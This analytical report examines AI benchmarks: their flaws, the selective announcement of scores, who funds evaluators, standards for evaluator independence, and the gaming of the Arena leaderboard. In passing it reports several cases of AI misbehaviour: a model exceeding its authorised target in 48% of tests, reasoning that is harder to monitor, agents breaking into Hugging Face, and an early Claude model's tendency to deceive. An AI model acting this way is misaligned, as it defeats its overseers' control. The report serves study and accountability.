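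Baack and colleagues argue that a high GPQA Diamond score suggests people can no longer oversee the model, because the test's creators wanted to study how people can supervise systems whose knowledge exceeds their own. That seems unconvincing, because a developer can use hard science questions to show that its model is good at science, whatever their original purpose.

### How sound the announced tests are

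In July 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI tools for scientific research, reviewed the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It estimated that 29% (±3.7 points) had answers that conflicted with published research. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reported that the experts who vetted the questions had spent only a few minutes on each and did not have to check the answers fully. The exam's organisers later checked biology, chemistry and health questions themselves and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers.

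Developers kept using the exam. More than 60% of its mentions in the 2025 announcements came after FutureHouse published its review, which Baack and colleagues take as a sign that criticism has little effect on a benchmark's popularity. *Nature* also published the exam the following January (University of Sydney, 2026). Continuing to use it was less careless than the 29% error rate might make it seem. Biology, medicine and chemistry together account for about 18% of the questions, so a 29% error rate there would affect roughly 5% of the exam. Errors on that scale hardly matter while the best models are far from full marks, and they lower every model's score by a similar amount. They matter much more as scores approach full marks, and the other subjects may contain errors too.

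Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for new tests of language models, and 29 experts assessed the quality of the benchmarks in the 445 that qualified. About 78% of these papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity, meaning that the test measured what it was supposed to. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

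Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when they compared models. AIME 2025 shows why these are useful. It has 30 problems, so one extra correct answer raises a score by 3.3 points. If a model has a 90% chance of solving each problem of this kind, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{30}} \approx 0.055$$

or about 5.5 points. A lead of three points on the most popular benchmark of 2025 could easily be luck. Running the test many times and averaging the results reduces the randomness in the model's answers, but there are still only 30 problems.

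Many of the review's judgements were debatable. When two experts assessed the same 46 papers, their average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also covers only benchmarks from conference papers. It leaves out company-made tests with no published paper, which readers have even less information to judge.

### Safety in the 2025 announcements

According to Baack and colleagues, none of the 231 benchmarks addressed bias, potential harms or safety. None tested, for instance, how models portray race and gender, or whether they resist prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or web page hijack the model. The nearest exceptions are a few tests of health advice, a category that Baack and colleagues define as covering accuracy and safety. The sample excluded system cards, where developers usually report safety tests, so the finding concerns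 what companies advertise rather than what they test. Even system cards can contain little testing for bias. In the recent releases that *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) lists, whenever developers assessed bias, they used only one or two bias benchmarks, always including the same test of social stereotypes.

At least one developer has since announced such results. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, includes a table of alignment tests, which check whether the model stays within the limits its users set. In one test, the previous model went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. But OpenAI labels four of the table's six rows as internal, and only one row includes a score for a rival company's model. Outsiders can't easily check the internal results or compare them with anything.

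### Marketing or maintenance?

Baack and colleagues conclude that developers now use the benchmarks they highlight more as "flexible narrative devices" for positioning a product in the market than as standard measuring tools. A simpler explanation is that developers replace tests that no longer distinguish between models with harder ones.

The 2025 sample offers some support for the simpler explanation. MMLU was the sixth most popular benchmark for models whose weights anyone can download, but ranked 35th for closed models. Many downloadable models are small, and MMLU can still distinguish between small models even though the best models have saturated it. Developers also moved from mathematics and coding tests towards tests of whether a model can plan a task and use software tools, which fits what the newer models could do. Of the 2025 top fifteen, only GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam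 appear in the GPT-6 Astra announcement.

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, where the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Its engineers had audited 138 problems that a model often failed and found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them. Every leading model they checked could also reproduce parts of some problems or solutions from memory. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after another audit estimated that about 30% of the new test's tasks were broken. A company that cared only about impressive numbers would have had little reason to withdraw the recommendation, because scores on SWE-Bench Pro had just risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

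Still, developers decide which tests to audit and when, and they have other ways to raise a score. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that the software used to run a test can shift a score by more than five points. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the results for its Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit". He said the team used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. If so, no single model had all the advertised scores. That is much worse than leaving out an unflattering test, but one case doesn't show how common the practice is.

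The Astra announcement shows signs of both motives. Its tables contain 40 rows, eight of which OpenAI labels as internal. Of the 27 rows that include a rival's score, one of Anthropic's Claude models beats Astra in five, including by almost eight points on Humanity's Last Exam. OpenAI also disclosed that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Despite these unfavourable results, a buyer would mostly see a model in first place, and readers can't know which other comparisons OpenAI ran.

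*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) assumes that developers regard a benchmark as important evidence of capability if at least two of five recent release reports cite it. That is a sensible way to pick benchmarks to audit, but developers could also cite the same benchmark for advertising, because a company that wants to claim a lead over its rivals needs a test that they have taken too.

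Baack and colleagues can't tell from their data whether developers favour tests that their models win, because the dataset records which benchmark each developer highlighted and how the developer labelled the result, but not the score. To find out, researchers would need the results that developers chose not to announce, or a list of tests that a developer had committed to before it knew the scores. For now, saturation is a good explanation for why old tests disappear, but it doesn't explain why the labels shift. Baack and colleagues have shown that developers have a great deal of freedom in what they present, but not that they generally use it to mislead.

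### Whether practitioners rely on published scores

*More than Marketing?* reports on interviews held in September 2024 with 19 people in the United States about how they use benchmarks. Eight worked on products, eight in research and three in policy. All of them used scores to compare models, but mostly to rule models out. One research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" that could end a project. Outside academia, a good result rarely settled a decision. A software developer said, "I've never seen someone launch or not launch" because of a benchmark.

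Interviewees who worked in product and policy wanted to know whether a model was good enough for a particular job. A senior engineer compared a benchmark score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but not for comparing the health of two people. A doctoral student working on medical AI found that scores on multiple-choice questions didn't reflect how models performed in clinical settings. Several interviewees wrote their own tests, and others judged models by hand.

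The interviewers recruited partly through their own networks and social media invitations, so the sample may overrepresent people with strong views about benchmarks. It also includes few people who buy AI systems for large organisations. Even so, the answers suggest that announced scores mainly get a model onto a shortlist. If that is typical, selective announcements probably do less harm to customers who can afford their own tests than to readers who can't, such as journalists and small firms.

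### Countries that import their tests

Governments that pay for national AI models face a similar problem, because they mostly judge those models on tests written elsewhere. Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, found that the best Indian model, Sarvam-105B, scored 90.6 on MMLU and 98.6 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The four frontier models they surveyed no longer reported either test. On Humanity's Last Exam, where comparison was possible, the Indian model scored 11.2 and the best frontier model 64.7. Ten of the 12 organisations that the Indian government supports had published no standard results in the areas studied. Agarwal and Jain stress that a missing score may mean a developer never ran the test, or ran it and did not publish the result. Avinash Agarwal works for an Indian government agency,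 and the paper argues that the state should make disclosure part of how it monitors the models it funds. Deshmukh (2026), in *The Geopolitics of AI Benchmarks*, an opinion piece for the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, calls for "evaluation sovereignty", meaning that countries should be able to design and audit their own tests. Both sources have a national interest in more Indian testing, but Deshmukh's main example is a practical problem. Fairness tests written in the West poorly capture stereotypes about caste and religion in India, so a model could pass them and still treat Indian users badly.

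## Who pays for benchmarks and evaluators

A developer that chooses which scores to announce may also have paid for the test. Hard tests are expensive because experts have to write and check the questions, and a thorough safety evaluation can occupy skilled staff for weeks. The money comes from developers, philanthropists, venture capitalists, customers and governments. A payer can influence a test without tampering with the results, by choosing the subject, seeing the questions early or delaying publication.

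### OpenAI and FrontierMath

The best-documented case is FrontierMath, a set of original, very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress and had relied mainly on philanthropic grants, introduced it in November 2024 with contributions from more than 60 mathematicians. The best models at the time solved under 2% of the problems, but on 20 December OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored about 25%. Epoch revised its paper on the benchmark the same day to thank OpenAI for its support, which earlier versions had not mentioned.

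In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch, posting on the forum LessWrong as Meemi, complained that Epoch had not actively told the mathematicians about OpenAI's money. Carina Hong, then a doctoral student at Stanford, reported that six contributors hadn't known OpenAI would have access that other companies lacked. Most of the six weren't sure they would have taken part if they had known. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted a mistake. The contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until about the time of the o3 launch. Epoch had told only some contributors that an AI company was providing money, and it hadn't named the company.

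OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the questions and solutions for most of the set, and had agreed only verbally not to train on them. Even if OpenAI kept that promise, it had an advantage, because a developer that can run the real test in private can compare versions of its model, find out which kinds of problem it gets wrong, and announce the version and settings that score best. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said he believed OpenAI's score was legitimate, but that Epoch couldn't vouch for it before running its own evaluation.

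Epoch then published OpenAI's terms of access and promised to give future contributors clearer information about funders. It also set aside about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. For a harder tier of 50 problems, released in July 2025, it kept 20 from OpenAI altogether. A model that had learned the answers would do better on the problems OpenAI could see than on the hidden ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro did the reverse when Epoch ran it on the harder tier in early 2026, solving 5 of the 28 visible problems (18%) and 10 of the 20 hidden ones (50%).

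This doesn't settle whether the o3 score was sound, since it concerns a later model and different problems. Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, and it scored about 10%, not 25%. The gap may have an innocent explanation. OpenAI may have used more computing power in December, Epoch had changed the problem set since then, and the released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested. But paying for the benchmark clearly let OpenAI announce a striking result four months before Epoch published a check on the released model, and most readers had no reason to think OpenAI had paid for the test.

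### Evaluators who take access instead of fees

METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, doesn't charge for its assessments. It is funded mostly by donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations that frontier developers' employees make or direct. It does accept free tokens, the units of text developers use to measure model usage, and uses them for evaluations and its own research and engineering.

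METR depends on developers more for access than for money. It can test a closed model before release only if the developer gives it access. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports on particular models. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with the model's developer, either OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three had no company involvement and cover Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose weights anyone can download.

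Developers have their own reasons to invite outside assessors. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), published by the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, says that outside assessments can build confidence in safety claims, make the methods more independent and supplement a company's own expertise. An assessment builds confidence only if it reassures people, so the company has an interest in whom it invites and what they publish.

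The terms of access can affect what readers learn. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information. Each company could redact that information, and could withdraw silently before approving its release. None could veto the final report, an improvement on earlier agreements that required METR to submit some reports for approval. METR stands by its conclusions, but wrote that its need for strong working relationships influenced the design of the exercise, including the option to withdraw silently, and made it slower to contest redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

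The restrictions mattered more in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that evidence was redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know that much of the evidence for the conclusions is missing, but they can't judge how strong it was.

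Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests whether models deceive people or pursue hidden goals, started in 2023 on philanthropic grants and has since tested unreleased models for OpenAI and Anthropic. It has also published joint research with OpenAI on training models not to scheme. Working together gives Apollo knowledge that an outsider would lack, but also more to lose if it falls out with OpenAI.

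The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI takes away some of developers' discretion over access. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), the code says that developers of models that could pose systemic risks need to give external evaluators free access for testing. This helps evaluators with little money, but it doesn't by itself determine which evaluators a company must admit.

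### Philanthropists and the choice of subject

Donors mainly influence what evaluators work on, since they have no unreleased models to withhold. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced a joint award with RAND, a policy research institute, from a funding programme housed at TED. METR's share, about $17 million, was for testing whether AI systems can act as autonomous agents, while RAND's parallel work focused mainly on how people could misuse them. In its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025), METR sought about $5 million for each of three lines of work in 2026: risk assessment, capabilities, and methods of monitoring AI systems.

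A grantmaker can also set the agenda by inviting applications on a subject it chooses. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, did this with a call for benchmarks of AI agents. British and American government institutes later used LAB-Bench (a test of biology research skills), Cybench (a test of hacking) and METR's tasks to examine Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. A private foundation's judgement about which abilities deserved a test thus influenced government testing of frontier models. The institutes could have used other tests, but a new institute in a hurry will probably start with those that already exist.

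Organisations differ on which donations they accept. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage founded after leaving OpenAI, promotes independent audits of frontier developers. The Decoder reported that by its launch in January 2026, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for a staff of 14, including money from employees of leading AI companies. Brundage described such donors as people "who know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. METR would refuse these donations. Brundage may be right about the donors' motives, but readers can't check them, and they don't need to under METR's rule.

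### Investors, customers and the companies on the leaderboard

Arena, known as LMArena until January 2026, ranks models by asking users to choose between anonymous answers. It began as a project at the University of California, Berkeley, supported by grants and donated computing. In May 2025 it raised $100 million from investors led by Andreessen Horowitz and the university's investment arm. In January 2026 it raised another $150 million, at a valuation of $1.7 billion. By then it was selling evaluation services to model developers and other businesses, at a rate of roughly $30 million a year. Its customers include OpenAI, Google and xAI, all of which have models in its rankings. Andreessen Horowitz has also invested in OpenAI, xAI and Mistral.

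Nobody has shown that a customer bought a higher rank on Arena's leaderboard, but Arena is under indirect commercial pressure. The developers on the leaderboard will pay for detailed evaluations only as long as they care about their rank, so Arena has a financial interest in keeping the ranking important to them. If the ranking stopped being useful, a company with $250 million of investors' money would find it much harder to say so and move on to something else than a university project would have.

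Artificial Analysis, which publishes comparisons of models' quality, speed and price, sells research subscriptions to businesses that are choosing a model and private benchmarking to AI companies. It doesn't charge for a place in the public comparisons, and its staff sometimes test services through anonymous accounts so that providers can't give them special treatment. Its early funding came from AI Grant, a start-up programme run by the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, who both went to work for Meta in 2025.

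Humanity's Last Exam was created by the Center for AI Safety, a philanthropic organisation funded largely by donations, and Scale AI, a vendor. They offered $500,000 in prizes for questions, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best and $500 for each of the next 500. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the center, has also advised Scale and xAI for a salary of one dollar each. In June 2025, five months after the exam came out, Meta, whose models are tested on it, bought 49% of Scale for about $14 billion. The questions already existed, so the purchase can't have influenced them, but it shows how quickly a test's ownership can change after other companies have adopted it.

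Vendors may also influence the debate about what good tests require. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue that benchmarks are only as good as the human judgement that goes into them, and that the elite expertise needed for the hardest questions is scarce. This is plausible and fits the errors reviewers found in Humanity's Last Exam. It also suits the commercial interests of micro1, which supplies human experts to AI developers, hosts the paper on its website and employs Mark Esposito as chief economist.

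Customers outside the AI industry usually want narrower evaluations. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for its clients. Its head of AI said in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) that many evaluations ignore how often a model creates software vulnerabilities and how much its responses vary. Paying customers can have these things measured, but they have little reason to publish the results, since a competitor could use them for free.

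Investors can also affect tests without funding any, by backing developers whose models score well. *Benchmark Mineability and the Financing of AI Innovation* (Chan, 2026) treats the link between benchmarks and finance as an economics problem. That link is hard to measure because a model with high scores usually also has a strong team behind it and growing sales, and an investor who backs its developer may have considered all three.

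### Governments as customers and donors

Governments pay some of the same organisations. METR gets a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI systems, and Britain's AI Security Institute is among its donors. Scale AI's *First independent model evaluator for the USAISI* describes an agreement to develop tests with the American AI Safety Institute, possibly in mathematics, reasoning and coding. Developers could choose to have their models tested once and share the results with institutes in several countries.

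These arrangements give governments expertise that they would struggle to hire, and let them direct it towards the risks they worry about. They also give evaluators income that a developer can't cut off. But governments aren't necessarily disinterested funders, since they may want a domestic company to succeed or prefer not to hear that their own rules are inadequate. The European AI Office has begun to discuss standards for evaluators, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop on their qualifications and independence.

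### The dispute over independence

In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators that now has 12 member organisations, published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent outside evaluations. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, founded and chairs the forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. METR's staff helped to write the standard. Under AEF-1, the developer must not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including equity stakes, and complete a checklist that covers whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

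The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter, goes further for evaluators with continuing access inside a company. Its signatories say that frontier developers should not own or govern such evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on the findings. They also want funding that lets an evaluator publish bad news without fear of running out of money. One signatory is Micah Hill-Smith, the head of Artificial Analysis. If Artificial Analysis has significant sales to developers, it could not meet these conditions, although its public comparisons don't require that kind of access.

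In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argues that these rules miss the main problem, which is that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move freely among all three. METR's donor list, for example, includes gifts recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies' investors paid for the groups that inspected oil companies. He applies METR's own test for conflicts, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would trust the assessment materially less.

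Bak-Coleman says that argument is about appearances and incentives, and that he isn't accusing particular people of bad faith. A donor with shares in Anthropic might want a gentle report on the company, but might equally fund evaluators out of fear of what AI companies are building. We can't tell which motive applies from the funding alone. The funding still justifies disclosure, because readers can't allow for an interest they don't know about.

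The second post is more specific. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, goes through AEF-1 and looks for conflicts that the checklist would miss. The question about simultaneous employment doesn't cover someone who left the developer last month, recently finished a consulting contract for it, or has a job offer from it. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman found real examples:

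- One person on METR's autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The checklist answer on simultaneous employment was still "No".
- A consultant who had advised OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4o.
- An economist who had left OpenAI for METR worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention the earlier job.

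METR disclosed the job talks in the same assessment, and it named OpenAI as the economist's previous employer when it announced the hire. These cases are therefore poor evidence of concealment, but they strongly suggest that the checklist is badly designed, because a less forthcoming evaluator could answer every question truthfully without disclosing ties like these.

Another gap in AEF-1 is that it doesn't expressly bar a developer's competitors from controlling the evaluator, though it bars the developer itself. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, would be one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. If Anthropic still holds the stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could continue the work. Nothing in the announcements suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire. Bak-Coleman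 contrasts this with the rules for American heart-disease guidelines, under which a panel member with ties to a competing manufacturer may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations affected.

Defenders of the evaluators reply that there are few qualified people to choose from. According to Curi, AI companies and safety officials say that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that former employees of frontier developers are well suited to judging models. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder wrote that safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how developers train their models, so METR has to compete with those companies for staff. Making independent benchmarks also takes unusual skill. Lambert (2026) observes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that developers know how to raise a score much better than anyone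 knows how to create a meaningful test at the frontier.

Some of the ties are personal. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, one of the lead outside investigators of the incident was married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. On that timeline, he was not overseeing OpenAI while his spouse was investigating it, but the timeline does not show whether he was already discussing the appointment.

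The scarcity of expertise is a good reason to hire former employees of AI companies, but it doesn't justify the gaps in AEF-1. Asking about jobs, consulting and offers over the previous four years would take an evaluator perhaps an hour and exclude nobody. The heart-disease rule would exclude experts with conflicts of interest only from the final judgement, which even a small organisation could usually manage. Banning anyone with past ties would be much more damaging, because it could leave an evaluator unable to understand what the company was showing it.

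### Findings and subjects

No one has documented a case in which a payer got an AI evaluator to change a score or reverse a conclusion. Such cases would be hard to find, and other fields give reason for concern. Reviews of drug trials, for instance, have found that trials sponsored by manufacturers more often favour the product. In the closest AI case, METR admitted that it omitted some unflattering claims and was slow to contest redactions. METR takes no fees, so the pressure came from its need for access. That pressure affected how much METR told the public about its conclusions, which it says it would still defend.

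There is also some evidence that evaluators are independent. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In 2025 Apollo advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4 because of its tendency to deceive, and Anthropic published that advice. Both evaluators disagreed publicly with a company they depended on for access. But two disagreements don't show how often evaluators softened findings before they were published. A better check would be to compare reports on the same model from two evaluators with different funders, each written without seeing the other's.

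The evidence that money decides which subjects people study is much stronger. OpenAI ordered 300 mathematics problems, and Epoch recruited mathematicians to write them. Open Philanthropy asked for tests of AI agents, and governments later used some of the tests it received. METR's case is less clear, because its founder and staff already worried about people losing control of AI systems and looked for donors who agreed. Even so, donors decide which research groups can afford to grow. Someone equally worried about how AI companions affect lonely people, for example, would need to find different donors, and until they did, the subject would have fewer tests.

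### Would a pooled fund help?

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a common fund so that developers don't choose or pay their own evaluators. Each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. Assessors who worked with a single company would have to rotate after a set period. The paper cites Enron as a warning, because its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from the company and overlooked signs of fraud.

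The sums look sufficient. Koivula and Tlaie put the top companies' capital spending at $19 billion to $100 billion each, which gives

$$0.0005 \times \$19\text{ billion} = \$9.5\text{ million} \quad\text{and}\quad 0.0005 \times \$100\text{ billion} = \$50\text{ million}$$

METR's three lines of work needed about $15 million in 2026, so two of the smallest contributions would have covered them with $4 million left over. But basing the charge on capital spending could let Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the developers that evaluators examine most, pay comparatively little. They have rented much of their computing power, which companies generally record as a running cost, while Google and Meta build their own data centres. Total spending on computing would be a fairer basis.

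A field experiment offers some evidence that the idea could work. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to commission yearly pollution audits from firms they chose and paid themselves. Working with the state regulator, Esther Duflo and three other economists randomly selected some factories, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool and sent other inspectors to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the selected factories reduced their pollution.

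The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from central payment. Its audits were also compulsory, and inspectors could return to a chimney and measure again. A voluntary AI fund would have neither advantage. METR already works without fees, yet it let companies withdraw quietly and accepted heavy redactions. A fund would do little about those problems unless companies also had to give access to the assessors it chose and let them publish.

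The companies could also put pressure on the fund. Koivula and Tlaie want the first money to come from the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the developers. If contributions are voluntary, a company unhappy with its assessor couldn't fire it but could stop paying, which would threaten everyone the fund supports. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors and assign them neutrally. Government oversight would make that body harder for industry to control, but its fees would also be opt-in, so it might have the same weakness. A legal duty to contribute would be safer in both cases.

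Rotating evaluators makes sense where many firms can do the same job, as in financial auditing. If only two or three organisations can assess whether a model might escape its developer's control, they would mostly replace one another, and each newcomer would spend months learning how the developer works. Keeping the same organisation but rotating the people who lead its assessments might preserve more of that knowledge.

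A single fund would also concentrate decisions about what gets tested. Koivula and Tlaie propose that the fund approve a set of evaluation methods, with advice from industry, academics and non-profits. An evaluator with an unpopular concern can currently seek money from a foundation, a government or a wealthy individual. If those funders decided that the fund made their support unnecessary, its list of approved methods could determine which risks anyone had the money to test. The fund would do less harm if it reserved part of its budget for questions that assessors proposed themselves, and if philanthropists kept paying for work outside it.

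## How public leaderboards reward some kinds of progress

Arena sells evaluations to companies whose models it ranks, but its ratings come from public votes. To rank higher, a developer can build a better model, build one that suits voters, or enter many versions and keep the one that does best.

### From votes to ratings

A visitor to Arena types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models, and picks the better one or declares a tie. Ranking models by their share of votes would flatter a model that mostly met weak opponents. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, explain that Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952 that also ranks players in sports and online games. Each AI model gets a rating, and the predicted result depends only on the gap $d$ between two ratings. The chance that A beats B is

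$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

Arena calculates the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. If users preferred model A's answer to model B's in 64 of 100 votes, and neither model had been compared with any other, A's rating would be 100 points higher. If B were rated another 100 points above model C, A should win about 76% of votes against C, even if the two had never been compared. A 15-point lead means winning only about 52% of votes.

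Predicting how model A would do against model C from their results against model B assumes that voters compared all three on similar tasks. If A beat B at coding and B beat C at poetry, we learn little about how A would do against C at either. Arena's mix of requests changes over time. The share in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. When Singh and colleagues simulated four models during a shift like this, retiring one halfway through changed the final ranking. By their count, Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 public models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. Retirement, official or not, affected 80% of proprietary models and 88% to 89% of open ones.

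Arena's voters are volunteers who choose to visit the site. Singh and colleagues say they lean towards software developers, and cite a sample of 33,000 conversations in which dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. When Arena introduced a ranking for expert-level requests in November 2025, 5.5% of all requests qualified, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Arena added rankings for particular occupations the same day, and one for questions about uploaded documents in March 2026. The main text ranking still mostly reflects what these volunteers like.

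Voters also favour some answers for reasons unrelated to quality. In 2026 Arena began turning some ordinary chats into contests partway through. It found that people favoured the answer on the left and models from the company that had answered earlier in the chat. Arena now estimates how many points each advantage is worth and excludes them from the ratings. It is harder to correct for voters who prefer a fluent wrong answer because they don't know it's wrong. In September 2026 Arena launched a leaderboard that accounts for factual accuracy as well as preference.

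### Private variants and unequal data

Singh and colleagues combined data from several sources, covering 2 million Chatbot Arena votes, 243 models and 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find unreleased models, they collected another 5,800 contests from the site in early 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in the weeks before it released Llama 4, and 16 more on the image leaderboard. Google had ten on the main leaderboard, and academic laboratories had none. Developers saw the private results and could choose which variant to release, and the other variants' scores were never published.

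Arena also showed some companies' models far more often than others'. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's contests, while no model from the start-up Reka exceeded 3.3%. More contests mainly make a model's rating more precise and don't in themselves raise it. But a developer that runs its own model for Arena receives every request sent to it, so more contests give it more data. Google received an estimated 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7% and another 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%.

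Arena data help predict what voters will ask next, because 7.3% of the requests from December 2024 reappeared word for word the following month. In one experiment, a small model trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons against a fixed rival. A version whose training data were 70% from Arena won 49.9%, but did no better on MMLU. However, another AI model judged the answers, which were to 500 stored questions, so the experiment doesn't measure how many points a developer would gain from Arena's voters.

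Eight of the paper's 13 researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The researchers disclosed this and said they started the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear unusually rarely.

### How much the best of ten gains

Suppose a developer enters ten variants that are all equally good. After about 1,200 votes each, a variant's measured rating has a standard error of roughly 10 points. Some variants will be lucky and others unlucky. The largest of ten random draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, so the best measured rating will be too high by about

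$$1.54 \times 10 \approx 15 \text{ points}$$

With 27 variants, the advantage is about 20 points. A rival that enters one model and must accept its score gets no such advantage on average.

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models to Arena. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Arena objected that the margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who can discard the lower score still benefits from the noise.

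If the variants differ in quality, most of the gain may be real. Suppose their true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, and measurement adds the same error of 10 as before. The measured ratings then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{20^2 + 10^2} \approx 22$, and the best of ten will appear about 34 points above the average variant. Four fifths of that, or roughly 27 points, is a real difference in how much Arena's voters like it, and won't disappear with further voting. A company that can test ten variants on the voters still has an advantage over one that has to guess which they will prefer.

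The paper's simulations are less useful for estimating the size of the effect. In its summary, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points, but in the detailed account, testing 20 raised it by about 50. Both results depend mainly on how much the researchers assumed the variants differed.

### Llama 4 and Arena's response

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. *The Leaderboard Illusion* recounts that one of the models Meta had tested privately went public in second place on the leaderboard. Meta had customised this model, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, to appeal to human voters, and anyone who downloaded Llama 4 Maverick got a different version.

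In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made the customisation clearer and that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, promised to add the downloadable version to the leaderboard, and said it would update its policies. Choosing the luckiest of several variants exaggerates a model's rating, but here the rating belonged to a model that people couldn't download. The episode is also consistent with Yann LeCun's later remark that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

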